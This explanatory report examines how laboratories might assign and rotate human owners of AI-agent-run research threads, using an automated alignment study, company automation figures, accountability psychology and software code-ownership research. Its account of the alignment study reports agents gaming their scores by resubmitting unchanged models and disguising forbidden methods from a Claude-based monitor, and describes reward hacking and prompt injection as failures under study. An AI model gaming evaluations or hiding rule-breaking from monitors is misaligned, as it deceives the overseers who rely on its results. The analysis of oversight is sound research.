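# Rotating human ownership of AI-driven research threads

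## What it means to own and rotate an AI-run line of research

Under rotating ownership, a laboratory names one researcher to answer for a line of research that AI agents mostly carry out, then passes the role to a colleague after some weeks or months while the agents continue working. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours without a person's help. Software teams, hospitals, audit firms and banks were rotating duties among people long before AI agents existed. For AI, the idea is still mostly a suggestion, as in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposal to rotate overseers.

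### One thread from question to result

What a person can own in an AI-run line of research depends on what the agents leave undone, as one recent project shows in unusual detail. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known ways in which language models misbehave. One of the ten was reward hacking, where a model exploits a proxy for the goal, such as a score, instead of doing what the user wants. The project tested whether additional training could make a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, reward-hack less.

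Four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up each earlier method as a recipe. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before it had any results. A monitoring agent checked the code against the project's rules, and another compared the code with the paper. After approval, the research agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, sent it to a separate evaluator, and posted the score for the others. It then started over in a fresh session, with a memory file as its record of earlier attempts.

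For each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved: (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score. It then took the geometric mean of these shares over the three to five benchmarks for that failure. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.34, compared with 0.62 under an ordinary average. A method gets zero if it leaves any benchmark score at its baseline.

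People made nearly all of their decisions in advance. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and the models, wrote the rules (no benchmark data in training, no copying from a stronger model) and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from every candidate benchmark before accepting it. They also decided that the final tests would use whichever leading method did best on a benchmark the agents never saw. For reward hacking, that benchmark was a set of choices between reward and ethics in text adventure games.

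By these standards the project succeeded. The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. However, the reported method for reward hacking lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by ten points. It still passed the capability check, which at this sample size only catches drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model lost nothing. In its short summary of the project, Anthropic writes that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". No part of the set-up could settle whether a model that cheats less and perhaps calculates worse is an improvement, so somebody has to decide and then defend the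 decision.

Deciding when to stop a run is similarly difficult, because early progress can be misleading. In a later experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. From the end of the first day to the third day, the best score rose from 17.13 to 18.25 on GLM and from 20.19 to 38.66 on Qwen. Anyone who had to stop one run at that point would surely have stopped GLM, but GLM reached 21.61 on the last day. Qwen's best result came 80 hours before the end, and the 112 attempts that followed used about 7,700 GPU-hours without improving on it.

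However, the 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started with ideas from experienced safety researchers performed about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The experiment did not test how much a person could add by following the work for weeks and changing its course midway, since the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw what became of them. The result does fit the division of labour that Anthropic reports from its own staff. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report from June 2026, lists what people still do better than Claude: picking the problems worth working on, judging how far to trust a result, and seeing when an approach will lead nowhere.

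Trust is the hardest of these to exercise at a distance. The project's monitor found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score; in others, it disguised a plan that the rules forbade. None of these cases became a reported method. But the monitor was a Claude model too, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

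This case was also favorable because good tests for the problem already existed. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the same three researchers write that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. In the paper, they more cautiously call the benchmarks "pre-specified", which is more accurate because fallible humans specified them. The danger is greater where no such test exists. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results can look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

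### How much research runs this way

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, up from below 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, work counts as AI-led when the system does most of it from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none of it ran without human involvement.

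Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used Claude to produce them. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, had Claude investigate how each kind of task gets done, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. The numbers also measure individual tasks, and one line of research may contain hundreds of tasks, so the numbers don't show that a quarter of Anthropic's research projects run like the one above.

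According to monitoring data in the same account, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Each week an automated monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts for further review, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition, a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, that ratio indicates how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. eWeek says people decide what needs doing and several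 agents at a time take on limited pieces of it. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Newer figures are scarce. At the end of October the Wall Street Journal still seemed to be using the August value of 26%, judging by the account of its report in Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026). On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised a further conclusion, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions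 to model training on its own. METR is an outside evaluator, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied, and McCandlish concedes that the company's heavy redactions make the work harder to check.

Both companies thus now automate research under human supervision, and human attention is scarce. Chen and colleagues spent roughly $4 an hour to run an agent and paid their human participants $150 an hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who describe an earlier automated project at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, complain that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Under these conditions, a researcher will soon be responsible for more than one line of work.

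### Six researchers and twelve threads

The example from here on is an invented group of six researchers with twelve research threads, two per person. A research thread is a line of inquiry with its own question, experiments and results. AI agents do most of the work on it, over days to months. One thread tests whether a change in training makes a model cheat less on its tasks.

The owner of this cheating thread is the one named researcher who answers for it and has the authority to redirect or stop it. Answering for a thread means explaining and justifying the work and bearing the consequences of how it is judged. A deputy follows the thread closely enough to take it over but does not answer for it. Rotation is the planned transfer of ownership from one researcher to another while the thread continues. Handover is the transfer itself, when information, authority and responsibility pass to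 the next owner. If the group moved all twelve threads on the same day, each researcher would have to explain two threads to colleagues and learn two new ones at once.

Ownership is easy to confuse with authorship. An author vouches for a text and keeps the credit for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are still authors of their paper no matter who runs their agents next. A researcher who wrote up the early results of the cheating thread is still an author after handing the thread to a new owner, but can no longer stop its training runs.

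A reviewer judges work that someone else has selected, and is then finished with it. The people at Anthropic who read about 50 flagged transcripts a week are reviewers in this sense. They may well catch an agent breaking a rule, but it isn't their job to decide whether the thread still addresses a sensible question.

A person on call responds to alarms during a shift. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and about two hours later Claude had traced the problem to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This kind of duty ends when the jobs run again. If the cheating thread relies on a poor benchmark, nothing crashes and no alarm goes off, so the owner has to notice the problem. One person can hold several of these roles at once.

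### What rotation might gain and cost

Moving the cheating thread to a new owner has two benefits. The new owner may see a mistake or a dead end that the previous owner had stopped noticing. More people in the group also come to know the thread, so work on it can continue if an owner resigns or is ill for a long time.

Rotation also has three drawbacks. A new owner needs time to learn the thread before judging it as well as the previous owner did, and needs more if the handover left something out. Someone who moves back and forth between several threads loses time and accuracy in switching. An owner who never stays long may understand a thread only well enough to repeat its conclusions, and not well enough to say what would overturn them.

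A side experiment in the project by Chen and colleagues shows what such an owner would miss. Agents optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in its input. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, and an owner who knew only that number could report a success. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%.

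Rotation does not obviously make owners more likely to lose track of their agents' work. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The employee was not talking about a change of owner. If people who stay with their agents' work can also lose track of it, a fair comparison would measure a new owner against real long-standing owners, including the gaps in their understanding.

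### Why the evidence comes from other fields

Nobody appears to have published a direct trial in AI research that rotated the owners of some threads on a schedule, left other threads with their owners, and counted the errors each group of owners caught. The six researchers could not settle the question by themselves either. Suppose a colleague plants one error in each of the twelve threads and the group rotates half of them. The new owners find five of their six errors, and the owners who stayed find three of theirs. This result would not show that rotation helps, because even if rotation made no difference, the eight errors found would be split at least this unevenly more than half the time. A useful trial would need many groups or many months.

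The available evidence therefore concerns other kinds of work, much of it from before AI agents existed. How far a finding applies to research threads depends on its cause. For example, if a hospital study found that doctors leave their doubts about a diagnosis out of handovers, the cause would be a person failing to pass on something they know, which can also happen between two owners of a thread. The rate might not carry over, because doctors hand over patients daily and an owner might hand over a thread a few times a year. Banks rotate staff partly to expose what a dishonest employee has hidden. A thread's owner is more likely to have made an honest mistake, which may be easier to find because nobody is covering it up, or harder because nobody suspects it.

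Programmers traditionally knew a piece of code because they had written it. The owner of an AI-run thread may never have written any of its code, so less knowledge may be lost when that owner leaves. The new owner can also ask an agent to explain the code, which makes older measurements of ramp-up time doubtful estimates for today. The direction of an effect found in older software studies will therefore usually apply to AI-run research better than its size.

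Pace needs particular care during a handover because the agents keep working while the new owner reads. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, agents tried about 150 methods on a single failure in at most 48 hours, so a researcher who spends two days studying the cheating thread's history could finish with as much new material left to read.

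## What makes a named owner accountable in fact

A laboratory that puts one researcher's name on the cheating thread relies on three claims: somebody has to answer for the work, and an AI agent can't; people who share a duty each do less than one person would do alone; and someone who expects to justify a judgment checks it more carefully first. The claims are plausible, but the evidence is narrower than they are.

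### Work that nobody answers for

Many companies have put AI agents to work without deciding who answers for them. Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe led the survey behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). It covered 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's press release, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Asked who is responsible for a serious AI error, about a quarter of the managers named the employee who used the agent, about a quarter named that person's direct superior, and about a quarter named the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Roughly one in ten named the vendor, and about as many didn't know. Korst told Bloomberg that senior leaders most often tell him they have never thought about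 the question, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*

One of Entrepreneur's examples shows why they disagree. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions caused the system to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but presumably somebody else had given the system access to the customer list and decided that its messages needed no approval.

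Each company could have a clear rule that differs from the others', so the split does not prove that any single company is confused. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. Only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes the decisions about AI in their company, compared with 53% of board members. When Asana, which sells software for managing work, asked workers whom they blame if an agent fails, 39% answered that nobody is responsible or that they didn't know, according to Startups Magazine.

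At least one person should answer for a thread, but several can. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among people. The person who gives an agent its task and the company that built the agent can both owe a full explanation for the same harm. On this view, naming an owner for the cheating thread settles whom colleagues ask first. The head of the group still has to explain why that researcher got the job, and the company that supplied the model has to explain the model's defects.

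### Why sharing a duty can weaken it

The standard evidence on shared duties is an experiment published by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968. Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until they heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

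These percentages describe individuals, but a laboratory cares whether anybody acts. If five real listeners had each independently had a 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one would go would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, practically the same as for a single listener. Diffusion of responsibility made each student less likely to help, but it didn't clearly make the victim worse off.

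The case for a single owner is therefore stronger when a task takes more than one quick action. One phone call can save a person having a seizure, but judging the cheating thread takes hours of connected reading, because a flaw may only show when somebody compares the benchmark chosen in the first week with the results of the third. Five colleagues who each skim a fifth of the log may spend enough time in total and still miss it. Darley and Latané's students were also strangers with no assigned duties, whereas six people who work together every day can ask each other who has read what.

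### Expecting to justify a judgment

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment on whether accountability makes people check more. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems when the aid raises no alarm, or to follow wrong instructions despite having better information in front of them. Students worked on a simulated flying task with an aid that was usually, but not always, right. The researchers told one group that they would have to justify their overall performance. Other groups had to justify either the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they tracked a target, and one group had nothing to justify.

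Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds, but those who answered for speed or tracking did not. What a laboratory asks its owners therefore matters. If the head of the group asks every month how many results the thread on cheating has produced, its owner is in much the same position as the students who answered for speed. It would be more useful to ask how the owner knows that the latest drop in cheating is real.

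Professionals responded differently in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues. Telling some of the airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no measurable difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever Mosier's team had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check. Still, researchers are more like those pilots than like students in a laboratory exercise, so merely naming someone as owner may do little to change how carefully they read.

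Lerner and Tetlock's review of such experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain the mixed results. People think more self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess. It also helps if the audience cares more about how they reached the judgment than about the outcome. People who have already committed themselves tend to put the extra effort into defending what they did. A laboratory that wants careful owners should therefore name them before the first results arrive and have a knowledgeable colleague question them about their checks.

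Accountability can also make people delegate less. The product managers interviewed for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) readily gave AI tasks for which they had little accountability, but hesitated to delegate specifications. The owner of an AI-driven research thread mostly can't delegate less, because the thread exists for agents to do the work.

### Managers who review an "AI employee"

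The experiment closest to AI-run research concerns office documents. In the preliminary draft *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe giving 813 managers in finance and human resources the same five documents, which contained planted errors, and 20 minutes to review them. Some managers read that they had produced the documents with an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and others that the author was Alex, a human employee on their team. The trial took place in January 2026, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

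Across all managers, describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Wiles and colleagues scored each review from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines the share of errors a manager caught and the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The average score was 0.48 when the AI was described as a tool and 0.004 lower when it was described as an employee. Managers assigned 59% of the accountability to themselves when the AI was described as a tool, and less than two percentage points below that when it was described as an employee.

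The much-quoted effects come from a subgroup, the managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts. In this subgroup, the score fell 16%, from 0.44 with the tool to about 0.37 with the AI employee. The managers assigned about nine points less of the accountability to themselves and about eight points more to the AI. Requests for an additional review rose from 50% to 72%. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by BCG, the consultancy whose researchers took part, reports an 18% drop in errors found for "managers", without limiting it to this subgroup.

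In the registration survey, 23% of managers worked at such companies. If the proportion was the same in the experiment, the subgroup had around 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description, which is small for a result that does not appear in the full sample. The descriptions also differed in how long managers had worked with the source. They had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it can be reasonable to check a familiar source less. However, Alex the human had also been there for six months, and managers who thought they were reviewing his work did not do worse.

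For ownership, the experiment's set-up may matter more than the 16%. Every manager had to sign off the documents and so was already the named person, yet they gave themselves only about half to two thirds of the accountability. Wiles still recommends naming somebody. "Every agent is owned by a person," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, and that person is responsible if the agent does something wrong. The advice is sensible, but her experiment did not compare agents with and without an owner.

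Other researchers have found the reverse, with people blaming the human more. According to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, when a morally serious mistake happens and it isn't clear who caused it, people assign more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. They do this even when they are the human involved. The researchers suggest that people see the AI as too constrained to be a moral agent. Giving the AI a job title and a place on the org chart might weaken that impression, which would explain why the two findings differ, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

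### Blame without control

Holding the owner responsible may be unfair even if everyone agrees to it. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) explains why. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can know what it will do and can control it, but the maker and operator of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be blamed for some harms. If an agent working overnight on the cheating thread invents a new way to disguise a forbidden method, its owner has neither foreseen this nor had a chance to prevent it.

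Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which people find someone to blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator who had little control over an accident can absorb the blame for it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Public discussion of the crash focused on the pilots' errors.

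A stop button can increase the blame an owner takes as a crumple zone. Accounting Today also describes research in which people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if a manual mode existed, even if unused. An owner who could have stopped the cheating thread on Tuesday will look guilty on Friday, even if they had no reason to stop it at the time.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a tracing condition for when it is appropriate to hold a person responsible. At least one person who designs or uses a system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition is too weak for a laboratory because any one designer or user can meet it. The engineer who built the agents' software might meet it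 for all twelve of the group's threads while the owners understand nothing. Ownership needs a stricter version, in which the named owner must understand the thread.

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap that Matthias described by separating answerability from blameworthiness, which he treats together. A person is answerable if she owes others an explanation in terms of reasons, and blameworthy if she deserves their resentment. In their example, an AI agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group, and over several weeks it declines so many meetings that one student no longer gets any supervision. The head did not foresee this, but she still owes the student an answer. She may justify the refusals by showing that the meetings they made room for were more urgent, or she may offer an excuse, conceding that her instructions were inadequate but arguing that she could not have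 known. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

Baum and colleagues call this answerability strict because it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that there was an earlier opportunity. Even if the head of the group could not foresee this particular case, she could take precautions against this type of harm when she wrote the agent's instructions and when she reviewed what it had done.

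The reply is convincing for an owner who has been with a thread from the start, but less so for someone who took over yesterday and has not had the chance to take precautions. It therefore leaves open who answers for an error made before a transfer, a question hospitals and on-call teams routinely have to settle. It also covers only the half of accountability that requires the owner to explain the work. Whether the owner should also suffer for a bad result depends on how good the explanation is.

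### What an owner needs besides the title

Naming someone as a thread's owner means little unless they know the work. For the cheating thread, the owner needs to know at least which benchmark the agents optimised against and how large a loss of ability their checks would miss. A researcher who knows only the latest score can't explain the test behind it, and so can't answer for the result.

Owners need time to know their threads, and the laboratory has to set it aside. Baum and colleagues require the person in charge to regularly read what the agents did and revise the agents' instructions. They write that organisations should treat this time as "non-negotiable", and they expect the arrangement to fail otherwise. A group leader who assigns a thread should be able to say which hours of the week belong to it and which other work the owner will drop.

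An owner also needs the authority to stop the work. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova, who is in charge of AI adoption at the software company Make, says of AI workflows, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that the named person must be able to change or suspend the workflow. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live. Where nobody can halt an agent, calling someone its owner is misleading. A researcher who needs two meetings before stopping a training run also has much less authority than it appears, because the agents can try many methods in the meantime.

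Finally, using this authority must not hurt the owner. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for an additional review when it cost them nothing. Only 45% asked when an unnecessary request cost them money and a justified one earned them some. Part of that drop was desirable, because the payments were meant to discourage needless requests. But it also shows how strongly people respond to a penalty for caution, and a researcher who stops a run that would have succeeded risks losing far more than a small payment.

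An owner can stop a thread too early or too late, as the week-long GLM and Qwen runs showed. If a laboratory criticises owners only for stopping too early, they will learn not to stop threads at all.

The group can promise that nobody's evaluation will suffer for halting a thread on reasonable grounds, even if the worry turns out to be mistaken. This protection should cover only the decision to stop. An owner who ignored a clear warning for three weeks should face consequences.

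### Twenty signatures

Suppose one researcher signs off on twenty threads every Friday without reading any of them. Each thread has exactly one owner, who may stop it without asking permission or fearing a reprimand. But an owner who hasn't read the work has no basis for choosing which threads to stop, so the authority is useless. A more diligent owner couldn't read it all either. If reading one thread's weekly work properly takes four hours, twenty threads take 80 hours, about twice a normal working week.

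Not reading can still be a reasonable choice for the individual. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how much effort to spend checking it. In the model, the worker's behaviour changes abruptly at certain thresholds, for example from delegating with checks to delegating without any, so a better AI can make the worker's results worse.

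Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Reading a thread takes its owner four hours, and an error that gets through takes the owner 40 hours to explain and repair. If reading catches every error, it saves the owner time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. With agents that make an error in 12% of weeks, the owner reads everything and no errors get through. The laboratory then buys better agents, which make an error in 8% of weeks. The owner stops reading, and all of those errors get through.

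Baum and colleagues would still require this owner to answer for the threads, and they count skipped inspection as a fault. But an owner who was assigned twenty threads by a superior has a fair excuse, since nobody could have inspected them all. The superior then has to explain the assignment. If the laboratory blames the owner alone, the person who signed for all twenty threads becomes a moral crumple zone.

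A colleague can detect the problem by picking one thread at random each week and asking the owner what result would overturn its conclusion. An owner who has read nothing will probably fail in the first week. An owner who knows fifteen of the twenty threads has a 75% chance of passing the first check, but only a 28% chance of passing four checks on different threads. The owner also knows in advance that a well-informed colleague will ask, which is the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found most useful.

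### Names on papers and on agents

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, took the same position that year. The medical editors' rules also require every human author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including helping to resolve questions about parts that somebody else did.

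These rules bar AI systems from being listed as authors, but they don't ensure that the listed authors read the paper. They also spread accountability across all the authors, and there may be dozens. Some medical journals therefore ask for a guarantor, an author who takes responsibility for the whole paper. A thread's owner has a similar role, but has to decide what happens next, whereas a guarantor vouches for a finished text.

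Companies that run many agents have begun to record a responsible person in software. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each AI agent its own identity, so that a company can control the agent's access much as it controls an employee's. According to Microsoft's documentation from late 2025, each agent identity needs a human sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether it should continue to exist. Microsoft uses "owner" for a separate role, the person who administers the agent technically. The owner of a research thread is more like Microsoft's sponsor, but also needs enough technical knowledge to judge the results.

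When a sponsor leaves the company, the system passes the role to that person's manager, which prevents agents from running for months under the name of someone who has gone. But the transfer doesn't give the manager any knowledge of the agents or time to learn about them. If two of the six researchers resigned in the same month, the head of the group would immediately become the sponsor of the agents on four threads, probably without having read any of the threads.

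## What software teams have learned about concentrating and sharing ownership

Software teams have argued for decades about whether each part of a program should have one person in charge. Their version control systems record who changed which file and when, so researchers can check the arguments against the bugs found later. Studies of this kind concern code that people wrote themselves, so they provide only limited evidence about agents.

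### Strong, weak and collective ownership

In 2006 the programmer Martin Fowler described three ways to divide responsibility for code. Under strong ownership, each module (a self-contained part of a program) has one owner, and nobody else may change it. Under weak ownership, each module has an owner, but colleagues may change it while the owner monitors their changes. Under collective ownership, the whole team is responsible for all the code, and anyone may change any part of it.

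The cheating thread has strong ownership because only one researcher can redirect or stop it. Ownership would be weak if any of the six researchers could give the thread's agents new instructions while the owner monitored the work, and collective if all six were equally responsible for the thread.

Advocates of agile development, a family of methods based on short cycles and close teamwork, recommend collective ownership. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023), the promised benefits include keeping critical knowledge when a developer quits and not having to wait for an unavailable owner. Teams follow the advice less often than its popularity suggests. Borg and colleagues cite one survey in which about half of 109 agile developers used collective ownership, and another, with 408 respondents in Finland, in which it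 was the least used of 16 practices.

Their own data come from 40 private codebases at 18 companies. Most changes to a file came from someone who had made either more than 90% of its changes or less than 10%. Code therefore seems to end up with a main author even if nobody appoints one.

Programmers' opinions don't settle which arrangement is best. *Governing the Commons* (Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews with 19 people about sharing code. The advantages included better code and less rework, and the disadvantages included more errors and a poorer understanding of the code. Sundelin and colleagues themselves studied an organisation that was moving from collective to weak ownership as it grew. A group of six could probably share its research threads more easily than a company with ten teams could share its components.

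### Counting who changed what

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) supplied the measures that most later studies use. It defines ownership of a component as the share of its changes made by its most active contributor. Contributors who made less than 5% of the changes are classed as minor, and the rest as major.

Suppose five people made 70, 20, 4, 3 and 3 of the 100 changes to a component. Ownership is 70/100 = 0.70, and the component has two major contributors and three minor ones. If the most active person had also made the minor contributors' ten changes, ownership would be 0.80 and there would be no minor contributors.

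Bird and colleagues calculated these numbers for the binaries (compiled files) of Windows Vista and Windows 7, and compared them with the faults found before each release and the failures reported after it. Large, complex or often-changed components tend to have more contributors and more faults, so the researchers also ran regressions that controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change.

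Even after these adjustments, binaries with more minor contributors had more faults and failures, and binaries with a dominant owner generally had fewer. Bird and colleagues' predictions of which binaries would be defective became much worse when they left out the minor contributors' work. They recommended that minor contributors discuss a change with an experienced contributor before making it, and that reviewers read it with extra care.

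### Outside Windows

The pattern was weaker in open-source projects. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), by Gall, Devanbu, Bird and colleagues, compared Vista with the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox, both open source. Ownership was most strongly related to failures in Vista and least strongly in Firefox. The more a project worked in the open-source style, the more team size mattered instead.

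Foucault, Falleri and Blanc then looked for the same relationship in seven open-source Java projects and did not find it (*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, 2014). They attributed this to the way open-source projects distribute work, with a few "heroes" doing most of it.

The 5% threshold may also be to blame. If a file has had 20 changes or fewer, anyone who made even one of them has a share of at least 5%, so the file can't have any minor contributors. A threshold that works for a large Windows binary may therefore be uninformative for a single file. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015), another analysis of seven open-source projects, did find a relationship between ownership and quality. But it concluded that nobody had yet shown that ownership measures add anything to simpler ones, such as the number of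 lines or recent changes.

In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka returned to Microsoft to study Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. They looked at both files and directories (folders of related files), and raised the threshold for a major contributor to 50%. Weak ownership was again associated with more bugs. They also used ownership measures alone to predict which files contained bugs. About 74% of the files they flagged did, but they found only 38% of all the files with bugs. For directories, the figures were 76% and 60%. A manager could use these predictions to decide where to look first, but could not assume that unflagged files or directories were free of bugs.

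*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. Bugs correlated with the number of major contributors, but not strongly with the number of minor contributors or the total number of developers who had changed a file. It is hard to tell why the results differ, partly because only three of the 79 papers on ownership that Koana and colleagues reviewed came with both code and data.

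Another problem is that "ownership" depends on what one counts. Suppose a programmer writes 900 lines of a 1,000-line file in a single change, and a colleague then makes 24 small changes to the other 100 lines. The programmer owns 90% of the file if one counts lines, but is a minor contributor with a 4% share if one counts changes.

In *Code Ownership*, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) compared these two ways of counting across 25 releases of seven open-source systems. For a typical file in five of the systems, the two methods had no developers in common. One reason is that 19% to 67% of files, depending on the system, did not change while programmers were preparing a release, so counting recent changes gives those files no owner. Ownership measured by changes was more closely associated with defects, but *Code Ownership* recommends counting lines when the purpose is accountability.

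The case for a dominant owner therefore rests mainly on evidence from Microsoft, where each product has hundreds of engineers. A laboratory group of six is closer in size to a team at Brightsquid, where the expected pattern did not appear.

### Why many contributors may not cause the defects

Even the Microsoft results don't show that having an owner prevents defects. Suppose a company has hard modules, which attract ten contributors and end up with 20 bugs no matter who works on them, and easy modules, which attract two contributors and end up with 4 bugs. Contributors and bugs would be perfectly correlated, but barring eight people from a hard module would still leave 20 bugs, and the remaining two people would have to do all the work.

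Bird and colleagues adjusted for size and complexity, which should remove some of this problem. However, they found that a minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that depended on it. The printing team, for example, might make a small change to the font code because printing requires it. A component with many minor contributors may therefore be one that much of Windows relies on. Its faults would then show up in more places, and more people would report them.

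Bugs could also increase the number of contributors, since a serious one may take several colleagues to fix. Greiler and colleagues checked for this by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership measures. The results were very similar, so this explanation probably accounts for little of the correlation at Microsoft.

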